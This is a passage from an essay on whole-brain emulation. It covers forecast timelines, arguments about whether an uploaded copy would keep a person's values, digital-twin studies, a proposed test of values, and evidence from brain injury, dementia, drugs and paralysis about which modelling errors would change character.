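The optimistic dates assume generous funding and no major setbacks. They also depend on automatic proofreading and a way to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, neither of which anyone has achieved yet. Without a way to infer activity, Schons thinks researchers might wait 20 to 50 years for equipment that could record a whole mouse brain. He allows about 20 more years to get from mouse to human, enough time for costs to fall a thousandfold if they halve every two years. If costs fell as fast as the cost of reading DNA did, this step might take less than ten years.

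His forecast is for a biologically faithful model of a human brain. An upload of a particular person could take longer, since he does not claim to know how accurate a copy would have to be to preserve someone's identity. The survey's median dates for humans probably reflect doubt more than calculation, because few neuroscientists have reason to follow the price of microscopes or the progress of tracing software.

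None of these dates accounts for much research done by AI on its own. Schons counts on machine learning for particular steps but otherwise extrapolates from past trends. Many AI researchers now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, well before the late 2040s. If they are right, human emulation will almost certainly come after AGI, because even the optimistic forecast for emulation is later and the field is too small and poorly funded to catch up. Only a long delay in AI or a huge increase in spending on emulation would be likely to reverse the order.

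AGI could then bring emulation forward a great deal. It could take over the proofreading, design better experiments and write the simulation software. These tasks account for much of the expected delay. It would have less effect on the physical work. Technicians or robots would still have to preserve, cut, swell, label and image more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue, and an expansion protocol now takes four to five days per sample. Finishing a human scan in one year would require building 16,000 microscopes, even if they become as fast as hoped.

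Biological experiments also take time. Neurons grown in a dish to test the rules of learning need one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to try the whole method on mice before destroying a human brain. To check whether a copied mouse still learns normally after six months, they would have to run the copy for a long time or find a way to speed it up. An emulation within a year or two of AGI is therefore conceivable, but only if most of these steps succeed on the first attempt.

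## The argument that a faithful copy would start with the same values

Suppose that engineers eventually scan a person's brain and run a working copy of it. There is a simple argument that the copy would start with that person's values:

1. A person's values are dispositions that the brain's causal organisation (which parts affect which, and how) produces.
2. A faithful emulation preserves that organisation, including the way it changes with experience.
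3. Two systems with the same causal organisation, starting in matching states, respond to the same inputs in the same way, apart from random noise.
4. So, given the same inputs, the copy would choose as the original would have chosen.

The third premise follows from Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation, under which the copy has the same rule as the original for getting from one state to the next. If the copy starts in a matching state, every later state will match too. Brains are noisy, so in practice the copy would match the original's probabilities rather than its exact states. If the original would tell a white lie in 30% of awkward situations, the copy would too.

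None of these premises is about consciousness. Someone who thinks an upload would feel nothing can still accept that it would return a lost wallet if the original would have. But the conclusion covers only what the copy would do, say and approve of. If caring about a friend consists partly in feeling something, the argument does not show that the copy would care in that sense.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

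In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a gradual way to make such a copy. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place. Other devices do the same until they have replaced every neuron. If each device sends exactly the signals that its neuron would have sent, the rest of the brain and the person carry on as before.

Chalmers uses this case to argue that the person would most likely stay conscious. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between full experience and none, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, a person might lose all experience of colour but keep describing sunsets and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too.

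This argument is about experience and assumes that behaviour stays the same, so it isn't separate evidence that a copy would behave like the original. It does help explain why running on a computer need not change someone's values. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts work together. A disposition to choose honesty over profit seems more like the computer than the rainstorm, since it is a tendency to act in a certain way.

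The replacements have to be very good, however. If each one changes nothing, so will all 86 billion together. If each is slightly wrong, random errors would partly cancel, but errors in the same direction would add up. For example, if a design fault made every device respond 5% too strongly to dopamine, the person might become more impulsive.

Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest kind of uploading, mainly because he is more confident that the original person would survive it. Whether the person's values are kept depends only on the upload's final organisation, so a perfect copy made all at once would preserve them just as well. Gradual replacement would still have a practical advantage, because friends might notice a change in the person's character halfway through and ask the engineers to stop.

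### If running a program is not enough for a mind

John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument against the idea that a computer could have a mind just by running the right program. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, Searle imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and receive sensible answers, but Searle does not understand Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand it either.

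Unlike Searle's rulebook, an emulation reproduces the activity of neurons. Searle responded by imagining a set of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He opens and closes valves as instructed and the right answers come out, but he thinks it obvious that nothing in the room understands them. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that, on this view, if chips gradually replaced your brain cells, you would probably go on speaking just as you do now but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". He thought this counted against Searle.

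An upload could behave like the original person even if it lacked understanding or consciousness. If Searle is right, it might promise to repay a loan, and then repay it, without understanding what a promise is. On the view Chalmers calls biological, that only living things can be conscious, it might do the same without being conscious.

Other philosophers also reject Searle's conclusion about the pipes. Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does", so the parts' lack of understanding doesn't prove that the whole lacks it. Andy Clark agrees with Searle about programs that follow rules for handling symbols, but thinks a system could have a mind if it matched the brain's workings in fine enough detail, which is what an emulation attempts to do.

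Two other objections, if correct, mean that the copy might also behave differently from the original. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that computation cannot account for consciousness, partly on the basis of Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems have limits. Chalmers accepts that a computer cannot run a faithful copy if neurons do something no computer can calculate, even approximately, but there is no good experimental evidence that they do. Mazviita Chirimuuta also casts doubt on the second premise, arguing that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it. Her objection is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry affects what it does.

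### Copies that are only partly faithful

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument, because early copies would probably leave things out. Three kinds of omission would affect a person's character in quite different ways.

**Frozen connections.** A brain's state includes its moment-to-moment activity, a, and the strengths of its connections, w. Both change, and the activity also depends on the inputs, I:

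a(t+1) = f(I, a(t), w(t)) and w(t+1) = h(a(t), w(t))

A frozen-weight copy simulates neural activity but never updates the synaptic weights, so they keep their values from the day of the scan. The copy might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes, because ongoing activity can carry some information forward. If it made a cruel joke and a friend explained why it hurt, the copy might understand and apologise. By the next day it would have forgotten, and it could make the same joke again. It would have the original's opinions from the day of the scan but not the ability to learn from being corrected, which is a large part of being a decent person.

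**Slightly wrong plasticity rules.** This copy would learn, but not quite as the original did. Suppose that a person's fear of dogs falls by 10% after each harmless meeting with one, and that the copy's falls by only 5%. After 20 meetings,

0.90²⁰ = 0.12 and 0.95²⁰ = 0.36

so the copy would have three times as much fear left as the original, although both began with the same amount. If the same error affected every kind of fear, the copy would gradually become a more anxious person.

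Long-term drug use is a reasonable comparison for a copy that runs on the wrong rules. Some antidepressants change how people react emotionally, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. These drugs act on molecules and leave most of the brain's wiring in place. The copy might likewise be recognisably the same person, but duller or quicker to anger. It could also end up in a state that no biological brain can reach, where the comparison with drugs would not apply. None of this would be visible on the first day, so the copy could pass any test of its starting values.

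An emulation might lack parts of the brain that human values depend on. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may be the easiest part to get working. Its structure is fairly uniform, and engineers can check whether a copy solves a problem more easily than whether it gets angry at the right moments. The largest maps of mammalian brain tissue so far are also of cortex. But much of what makes people care about things depends on deeper regions. The hypothalamus helps to control hunger, sexual desire and stress, the amygdala is important for fear, and small groups of cells in the midbrain and brainstem supply much of the brain's dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline.

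A copy of the cortex alone might reason well but not care about anything. It would probably still know that cruelty is wrong, because a lifetime of experience had shaped its connections, but it would lack the signals that once made cruelty upsetting. It might not have the motivation to do anything.

Engineers would then be tempted to get the copy working with an artificial reward signal, as Minnick and colleagues did when they supplied dopamine to their simulated fly from outside. The copy would learn to pursue whatever produced that signal, and its human cortex would make it better at doing so. The main reason to expect an upload to be kind is that it would have the parts of the brain that make people kind, and that reason does not apply to a copy without them.

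### Whether love needs a living body

Some people reject the first premise and say values depend on more than the brain. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts", and said she values her connection to nature and other people. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff wondered what would make a virtual life satisfying or give it a sense of purpose.

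A stronger form of the objection is that people love and trust one another partly because they are fragile. A baby that nobody loves may die, and an adult who cannot trust anyone will struggle when ill or old. An upload does not need food or a nurse, so it might have no use for love or courage. On this view, we should not expect a copied brain to work as before without the body that needs these things.

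This confuses why people came to have their values with what sustains those values now. Human fragility helps explain why people evolved to love their children. But a father does not stop loving his daughter when she grows up and no longer needs him, because the attachment is by then part of how his brain works. A faithful copy of his brain would have the same attachment. People paralysed from the neck down can also love, so love does not depend on being able to move.

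Paralysed people still have hormones, hunger and a beating heart, though, so we can't infer from them what would happen to a brain without any bodily signals. The same brain also makes different choices on cocaine. This is consistent with the copying argument, which is only that a faithful copy would make the same choices given the same inputs, but those inputs have to include the chemicals that reach the brain in the blood.

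The best reply is that engineers could simulate the body as well. They would need to simulate only the signals the brain receives from the body and how those signals respond to what the brain does, not every cell.

| What engineers would have to simulate | Examples | What might go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve signals from inside the body | Heartbeat, breathing, pain, a full stomach | Fear and disgust lose their physical side |
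| Chemicals in the blood | Adrenaline, cortisol, sex hormones, sugar | Stress, desire and mood stop varying normally |
| Needs that grow until the copy acts | Hunger, thirst, tiredness | Much of everyday motivation disappears |
| Sleep and daily rhythms | Slow waves during deep sleep | Memory and temper get worse |
| Touch and expression | A hug, a smile that others can see | Affection becomes harder to give and receive |

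The signals between brain and body have to run in a closed loop. When a person sees a snarling dog, the brain triggers a release of adrenaline, which speeds up the heart. The brain then senses the racing heart, which can add to the fear. A copy fed a recorded heartbeat of 60 beats a minute would recognise the danger, but its body would still seem calm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ziemke argued in 2016 that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. Searle would reply that sensors only give a computer more symbols to process. This objection is again about understanding, and it does not imply that the copy would choose differently.

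A simulated body would probably be enough for the copy to start with the original's values, though its situation would differ from the original's. Simulated hunger would feel urgent (if the copy felt anything), but it would not kill, and the copy would know that. Whether knowing this would change what the copy cares about over the years is a separate question from which values it starts with.

### Replicas made from a person's answers

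Chalmers also considers "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds someone from videos, writings, medical records and other people's memories. He thinks good enough records might yield something close to a working equivalent of the original brain. In the nearest current method, which is much cruder, researchers give a language model a long list of one person's answers and ask it to reply to new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin, although it contains nothing from the person's brain.

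Early results from language-model replicas of people looked impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects. Park and colleagues built replicas of 1,052 people from interviews, and Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans for the Twin-2K-500 dataset. People do not always give the same answer twice, so both teams divided each replica's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering again later. A score of 1 means the replica predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier or later do (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). Park's replicas scored 0.86 and Toubia's about 0.88.

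But a replica can score well without capturing anything specific to the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 project back for 19 new studies, on topics from politics to luxury goods. They compared each person's answers with their replica's on 164 outcomes. They also tested simpler models with less information or none.

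| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. Replicas given hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than replicas given 14 demographic facts. The correlation did improve, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the replicas relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they represented.

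*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separately measures two kinds of correlation between replicas' answers and people's. The correlation across people tests whether the replicas predict who will answer a question higher and who lower, while the correlation across questions tests whether a replica reproduces one person's pattern of answers. A high correlation across questions is often easy to achieve, because nearly everyone agrees on some comparisons, such as that murder is worse than littering. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) discusses a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. Because such shared judgments can produce a high correlation, this result is little evidence that a model can reproduce a particular person's moral views.

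More recent studies reached similar conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that replicas could reproduce the average results of experiments but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Randomly shuffling the replicas' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged. Newer models and richer information about each person improved some results, but not reliably. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. The models' estimates were often close to the scores typical of people in general, although GPT-4 did better in some cases.

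Future replicas may well predict individuals much more accurately, but they would still copy a person's answers and not the causes of those answers. A good match on familiar questions would therefore be only weak evidence of a match on unfamiliar ones. A faithful emulation would not have this problem, because it would also copy whatever caused the original person's choices. It would partly share the problem if engineers fitted many of its settings to that person's answers.

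### How to test whether the values are the same

A scan would probably destroy the brain, so the original person would have to supply the evidence beforehand. Asking the copy the same questions would not work, because it could repeat the person's answers from memory.

One solution is to write moral cases in sets of three, with the same structure but different details. The cases could resemble those in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), one of which asks whether a donated kidney should go to a 32-year-old with two dependants or an 18-year-old with none. A matching case might change the ages slightly, or replace the kidney with a place on a rescue boat. The person answers the first case in each set, then the second two weeks later, shortly before the scan. The copy answers the third. The engineers who build the copy never see the answers.

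The test needs three numbers. S is how often the person's two answers agree. C is how often the copy agrees with the person's second answer. B is a baseline, which is how often someone else of the same age and background agrees with that answer. Then

score = (C − B) / (S − B)

A score of 1 means that the copy agrees with the person as well as the person agrees with themselves, and 0 means that it agrees no better than a similar stranger does. Suppose S is 85%, C is 82% and B is 75%. The score is (82 − 75) / (85 − 75), or 0.7. If we just divided agreement by the person's own consistency, S, as the replica researchers did, the copy would score 0.96, but a similar stranger would score 0.88.

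This takes many cases. With 100 sets, chance alone would typically shift each percentage by about four points, more than the gap between the person and the copy in this example. With 1,000 sets, the shift would be about one point. The most useful cases are those where the person disagrees with most people, because a copy with merely typical values would get them wrong.

The copy should also see the cases in the same order and layout as the person did. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, swapping the positions of the two patients changed one Claude 3.5 model's choice in 36% of cases and GPT-4o's in 7%. Human choices can also depend on presentation, so a difference in layout could be mistaken for a difference in values.

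A language-model replica of the same person should take the test too. If it scored as high as the emulation, the written cases would be no evidence that the emulation had captured anything more than the person's opinions.

Written answers would not be enough, because a copy of the cortex alone might choose the right patient every time by remembering what the person believed. The test should also include choices that require a sacrifice, such as giving up an afternoon to help a friend or passing up a chance to cheat unseen, and compare them with what the person did in similar situations before the scan. The testers should also give the copy a good reason to change its mind about something and ask again a week later, because a frozen copy would have forgotten the conversation.

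## Evidence from people whose brains or bodies have changed

An emulation with errors would in effect be a person with an altered brain. Nobody can study one yet, but neurologists have studied many people whose brains changed through injury, disease or medication. Some of these patients' morals changed while their memory and intelligence stayed almost intact. These cases are the best available guide to which errors in an emulation would change someone's character.

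The comparison between injured patients and faulty emulations is loose. An injury usually destroys tissue in one place, while a modelling mistake could affect every synapse of a certain type. After an injury, the rest of the brain adapts over months, which a copy with frozen weights could not do. Being ill can itself make a patient irritable or withdrawn. Some software mistakes would have no equivalent in any human brain, so a copy could go wrong in ways that no patient has.

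### Moral judgement without the usual feelings

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People who suffer damage to it as adults usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six people with prefrontal damage on both sides of the brain, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven involved "impersonal" harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar so that it hits one person instead of five. The other 21 involved "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Each scenario ended with a question about whether the participant would take the action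 described.

All three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. They also agreed on eight of the personal ones, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, which nearly everyone rejected. The groups differed on the 13 hardest scenarios, in which a personal harm would prevent a greater one, such as smothering a baby to save several people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If healthy people said yes 30% of the time, for example, the patients would say yes about 67% of the time.

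The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143, so low intelligence does not explain their answers. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the relevant rules, such as helping as many people as possible and not hurting anyone, but lacked the emotional reaction that usually settles a conflict between those rules. A philosopher might approve of the same choices after careful thought, so the answers alone are not a sign of bad values. They matter for uploading because an injury, rather than an argument, seems to have changed them.

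The finding comes from only six patients, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies with the same pattern in patients with this damage, other frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia. Healthy people who react strongly to such dilemmas, measured by how much their skin sweats, are less willing to approve of the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage approve of it without that reaction, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they also tend to judge an act by its result and overlook the intention behind it. A failed attempt to poison someone may therefore seem less wrong to them than to most people.

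Ventromedial damage does more than reduce emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that this game involved real money, whereas nobody had to act on the moral dilemmas. A copy with a similar fault might care less about strangers but still get angry when treated unfairly.

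The age of injury also matters. People injured before about 16 can develop severe antisocial behaviour that resists every attempt to correct it, according to *The neurobiology of moral sense*. Those injured as adults had already learned society's rules with a healthy brain. An uploaded adult would have too, so a copy with similar damage would probably remember the old rules but might struggle to learn new ones.

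Damage to the hippocampus, which usually impairs memory, may shift moral judgement in the opposite direction. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage were less willing than healthy people to harm one person for the good of many, and that the dilemmas upset them more. But *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver and colleagues, 2016) found that people with similar memory problems made largely normal judgements. Both studies were small, so the effect of hippocampal damage remains uncertain.

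### New crimes after a brain injury

Answers to imaginary dilemmas are weak evidence of how people behave. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, searched the medical literature and found 17 people whose crimes had a clear link in time to a brain injury, stroke or tumour. Fifteen had no record of crime before the damage, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape and murder.

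The 17 patients had damage in different places. It was most often in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, but in at least seven patients it did not reach either. To find out what the cases had in common, the team used lesion network mapping. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at each patient's damaged spot. In all 17 cases, these regions included the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. The pattern differed from that of 63 injuries with other symptoms, and it appeared again in 23 offenders whose injuries had a less certain link to their crimes.

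Neuroscientists now disagree about this method. In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues reported that it gives nearly the same map for any condition, and even for imaginary injuries placed at random, because every map draws on the same scans of healthy people (The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*). Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and worked on the crime study, replied with Shan Siddiqi that researchers can solve the problem by comparing each condition with others. Van den Heuvel doubts that such tests are enough, while František Váša of King's College London thinks the truth is somewhere between the two views (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Darby and colleagues did compare their cases with other injuries, so their result is more reliable than a map with no comparison, but less secure than it seemed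 in 2018.

*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 people who became aggressive after brain damage and found two separate networks, one that seemed to involve motivation and one that seemed to involve self-control. But it does little to settle the matter, because it used the same method as the 2018 study and 29 of the patients were in both.

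A 2025 study took a different approach, looking at the brain's long-distance connections. It compared 17 people who became criminals after a brain injury with more than 700 people whose injuries had other effects. The part most often damaged in the 17 was the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the orbitofrontal cortex to the amygdala. Filley (2026), one of the neurologists involved, stresses in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* that many people with damage to this bundle never commit a violent crime. The 17 cases came from the published literature, so some may be the same people whom Darby's team studied.

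If the finding holds up, it is a problem for emulation, because tracing software that broke enough of the bundle's axons in the reconstruction would in effect cut the bundle, and the copy's memory and speech might still seem normal.

The dispute over networks doesn't change the observation that some law-abiding people begin to commit crimes after a brain injury, though this is uncommon. Darby and colleagues cite studies in which violence or crime followed about 9% of traumatic brain injuries and 14% of frontal lobe injuries, and some of those people would have offended anyway. An expert told the Science Media Centre that doctors are also more likely to publish a case in which an injury seems to explain a crime. A similar fault in a copy would therefore raise the risk of crime, but most such copies would probably stay within the law.

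### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes. In its behavioural variant, personality and conduct change first, often years before memory fails. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of crime and similar behaviour in people with dementia or related diseases.

| Condition | People studied | Average share with criminal behaviour |
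|---|---|---|
| Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia | 339 | 53% |
| Semantic variant, which erodes the meanings of words | 191 | 35% |
| Vascular or mixed dementia | 227 | 17% |
| Huntington's disease | 312 | 16% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 223,169 | 12% |
| Parkinson's disease with dementia and related conditions | 10,727 | 6% |

The definition of criminal behaviour was broad, covering murder and theft but also traffic offences and urinating in public. Most of the offences were minor. The studies also used different sources, from police registers to medical records. When Schroeter and colleagues compared the behavioural variant with Alzheimer's disease using only studies that had measured both in the same way, the odds of criminal behaviour were still about eight times as high in the behavioural variant.

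Most patients with frontotemporal dementia who broke the law had no earlier criminal record. Finnish police records covering about 90,000 people with dementia show more offences than usual in the four years before a diagnosis of frontotemporal dementia and fewer afterwards. Offences probably fall partly because families start to supervise the patient once they know about the illness. The friends of a faulty copy of someone's mind might also take a long time to realise that something was wrong.

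Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, usually affects memory first. People with Alzheimer's can forget their children's names and still be as kind as before. The contrast is imperfect, since the disease eventually damages much of the brain, but it suggests that a copy could lose many memories without becoming a worse person.

### Who still seems like the same person

For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives and carers of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly causes paralysis. They asked about the patient's symptoms and whether the patient still seemed like the same person.

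Changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion had by far the largest effect on the answers. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers controlled for other symptoms. Frontotemporal dementia therefore changed the patient's perceived identity more than the other two diseases did. Relationships also suffered most when the patient no longer seemed like the same person.

The survey recorded relatives' impressions at a single point in time. A wife who feels betrayed may describe her husband as both less moral and less like himself, which would make the two seem more closely linked. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that people who call someone "a different person" usually mean that he has changed a great deal, not literally that someone else has taken his place. The survey is therefore better evidence of what families care about than of whether a person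 survives.

The direction of the change also seems to matter. Kevin Tobia gave people stories based on Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848. Participants were more likely to call him a different person when he had become cruel than when he had become kind. Friends of an upload might likewise overlook an error that made it more generous than the original, even though its values would have changed just as much.

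### Drugs that change what people choose

For mistakes in a copy's chemistry, which a connectome would barely show, drugs are a closer match than injuries.

Citalopram is an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose and compared its effects with those of a placebo and another drug. On citalopram, people were less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save several. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Ventromedial damage has the opposite effect on both tests. The drug had a stronger effect on people who were already more empathetic.

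In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) replaced the imaginary dilemmas with real choices. Participants could earn more money by accepting more electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. Most people demand more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram made people less willing to inflict shocks on anyone. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced the extra concern for the stranger. Neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt.

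One explanation is that serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to end badly. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes experiments in which modestly lowering people's serotonin removed their usual hesitation in the face of possible punishment. If so, the drug might change how readily people act without changing what they care about. The experiments also used single doses, and the brain may adapt to a drug taken for years. They are good evidence that serotonin can shift a moral choice but weak evidence that it can transform someone's character.

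The effects of dopamine drugs on people with Parkinson's disease are larger and better documented. The disease kills neurons that make dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, which activate the same receptors as dopamine. Some develop an impulse control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German medical guideline, reports that 14% of patients had at least one of these disorders in the largest survey, which covered more than 3,000 patients. The rate was about 17% among patients taking agonists and 7% among the rest. The guideline also cites a French study in which 46% of patients on agonists developed such a disorder within five years.

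Other surveys give different rates because their questions differ. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 45% of European patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour, but that figure includes excessive hobbies. About 15% reported compulsive shopping and 4% compulsive gambling. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the lifetime rate of compulsive gambling in the general public at 0.9 to 2.5%.

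People with Parkinson's are an especially striking example because doctors generally describe them as cautious, punctual and hard-working. A man who has never placed a bet may gamble away his savings within months of starting a new pill. If he is ashamed of it, the drug has changed what he chooses but not what he approves of, so only part of his values has changed.

The drugs are probably the main cause, since patients who take them have more of these problems than patients who don't. In the PRISM survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists. This is mildly encouraging for uploading, because engineers who found a similar fault could correct it. But they would have to notice it first, and most patients on these drugs never develop a disorder, so a dopamine setting that was harmless in ten test copies might still seriously harm the eleventh.

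### Paralysis and emotion

If feelings depend on signals from the body, people who lose many of those signals should feel less. A spinal injury in the neck cuts off most sensation from below it and much of the brain's control over sweating and heart rate.

In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was paralysed himself, published interviews with 25 men who had spinal injuries. Many said they felt less anger and fear than before, especially those with injuries high in the spine. Some said they still acted angry but no longer felt the heat of it. They also reported becoming more sentimental and crying more easily.

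Most later studies did not find a general loss of emotion. Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues reported in 1988 that people with spinal injuries still had intense feelings, including fear. Pilar Cobos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2002 after comparing patients' feelings before and after their injuries and showing them emotional pictures. Hohmann had asked his subjects to remember how they felt years earlier, and the men may have calmed down with age.

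People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can usually move only their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French patients' association in 2011. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who replied may have been happier than those who did not, and some needed a carer's help to answer. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need a working body to care about their lives.

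All of these patients keep some bodily signals, however, including those from the heart and gut that travel through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord. Patients with pure autonomic failure, a rare disease, come closer to losing these signals in one respect, because the nerves that speed up the heart and make the skin sweat fail. In a 2004 study by Hannah Heims and colleagues, they did about as well as healthy people on tests of social understanding and decision-making. Evidence from paralysis therefore counts against the strong claim that love or conscience needs a normal body.

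### Isolation

Surroundings may matter more than movement. In a 2020 study, Livia Tomova and colleagues kept 40 people alone for ten hours, without phones or social media. Afterwards, a dopamine-rich part of the midbrain responded to pictures of people enjoying company much as it did to pictures of food after ten hours without eating. A copy with an accurate midbrain would presumably crave company too, whether or not it needed anyone's help.

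Longer isolation can do more harm. The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian examined 14 American prisoners in solitary confinement in the early 1980s and described panic, hallucinations, paranoia and violent fantasies. But the prisoners were suing over their conditions, so they had a reason to emphasise their suffering. A year-long study of Colorado prisoners, published in 2010, found that those in solitary did not generally get worse. Critics argued that its questionnaires were unreliable and that its comparison groups had also spent time in isolation.

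Prisoners are also being punished, so volunteers in remote places are a helpful comparison. Alexander Stahn and colleagues scanned nine people before and after 14 months at an Antarctic research station. Part of the hippocampus had shrunk by about 7% compared with controls. The crew had each other for company but spent months in darkness and in the same few rooms, so the cause could be monotony as much as loneliness.

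These findings are relevant to how people treat a copy as well as how they build it. Even a perfect copy could become frightened and hostile if its owners kept it isolated, because the original person might have reacted the same way.

### Which mistakes would matter most

The table ranks possible mistakes by how much they would probably change a copy's character. The ranking is a judgement, because no study has compared all of these changes in the same people.

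| Mistake in the copy | Likely effect | Strength of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty links between the prefrontal cortex and regions for emotion | Less guilt and compassion, with normal intelligence | Good for moral judgement, moderate for crime |
| Too strong a response to dopamine | Compulsive behaviour in a minority of copies | Good |
| Wrong response to serotonin | More or less willing to harm others | Moderate for small, brief effects |
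| No bodily signals | Perhaps duller fear and anger | Weak, because no patient has lost them all |
| Missing memories | Forgetful, but still recognisably the same person | Moderate |

The mistakes at the top of the table would be easy to miss, because a copy with any of them could still recognise its family, pass an intelligence test and explain why stealing is wrong. Engineers would learn more by watching how it reacted to someone in pain, or what it did with its money over several months. They should not rely on what the copy says about itself, because people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia are often unaware that they have changed.

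Engineers cannot learn from human cases how accurate a copy has to be. A lesion destroys a region and a pill has a known dose, but nobody knows whether making every synapse in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex 10% too weak would have no effect or be as bad as an injury. The lobster simulations suggest that some circuits tolerate large errors and others do not. Researchers could begin to find out by introducing such errors into an emulated mouse and watching how it treated other mice, though they would learn little about guilt this way.

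## Whether human values would make an uploaded person safe to trust

An uploaded person could keep all of their values and still be dangerous, because many people have values that are bad for those around them. A faithful copy of a swindler, for example, would still be willing to cheat people. People who live alongside an upload will care mainly about how it treats them, and human values don't guarantee good treatment.

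### The case for trusting an upload

The hopeful view is that if someone is going to build a mind more capable than any living person, it might be safer to start with a person. People have thousands of years of experience with human motives, so they know roughly what others want and what makes them angry. Nobody has that kind of experience with the motives of an AI system produced by training.

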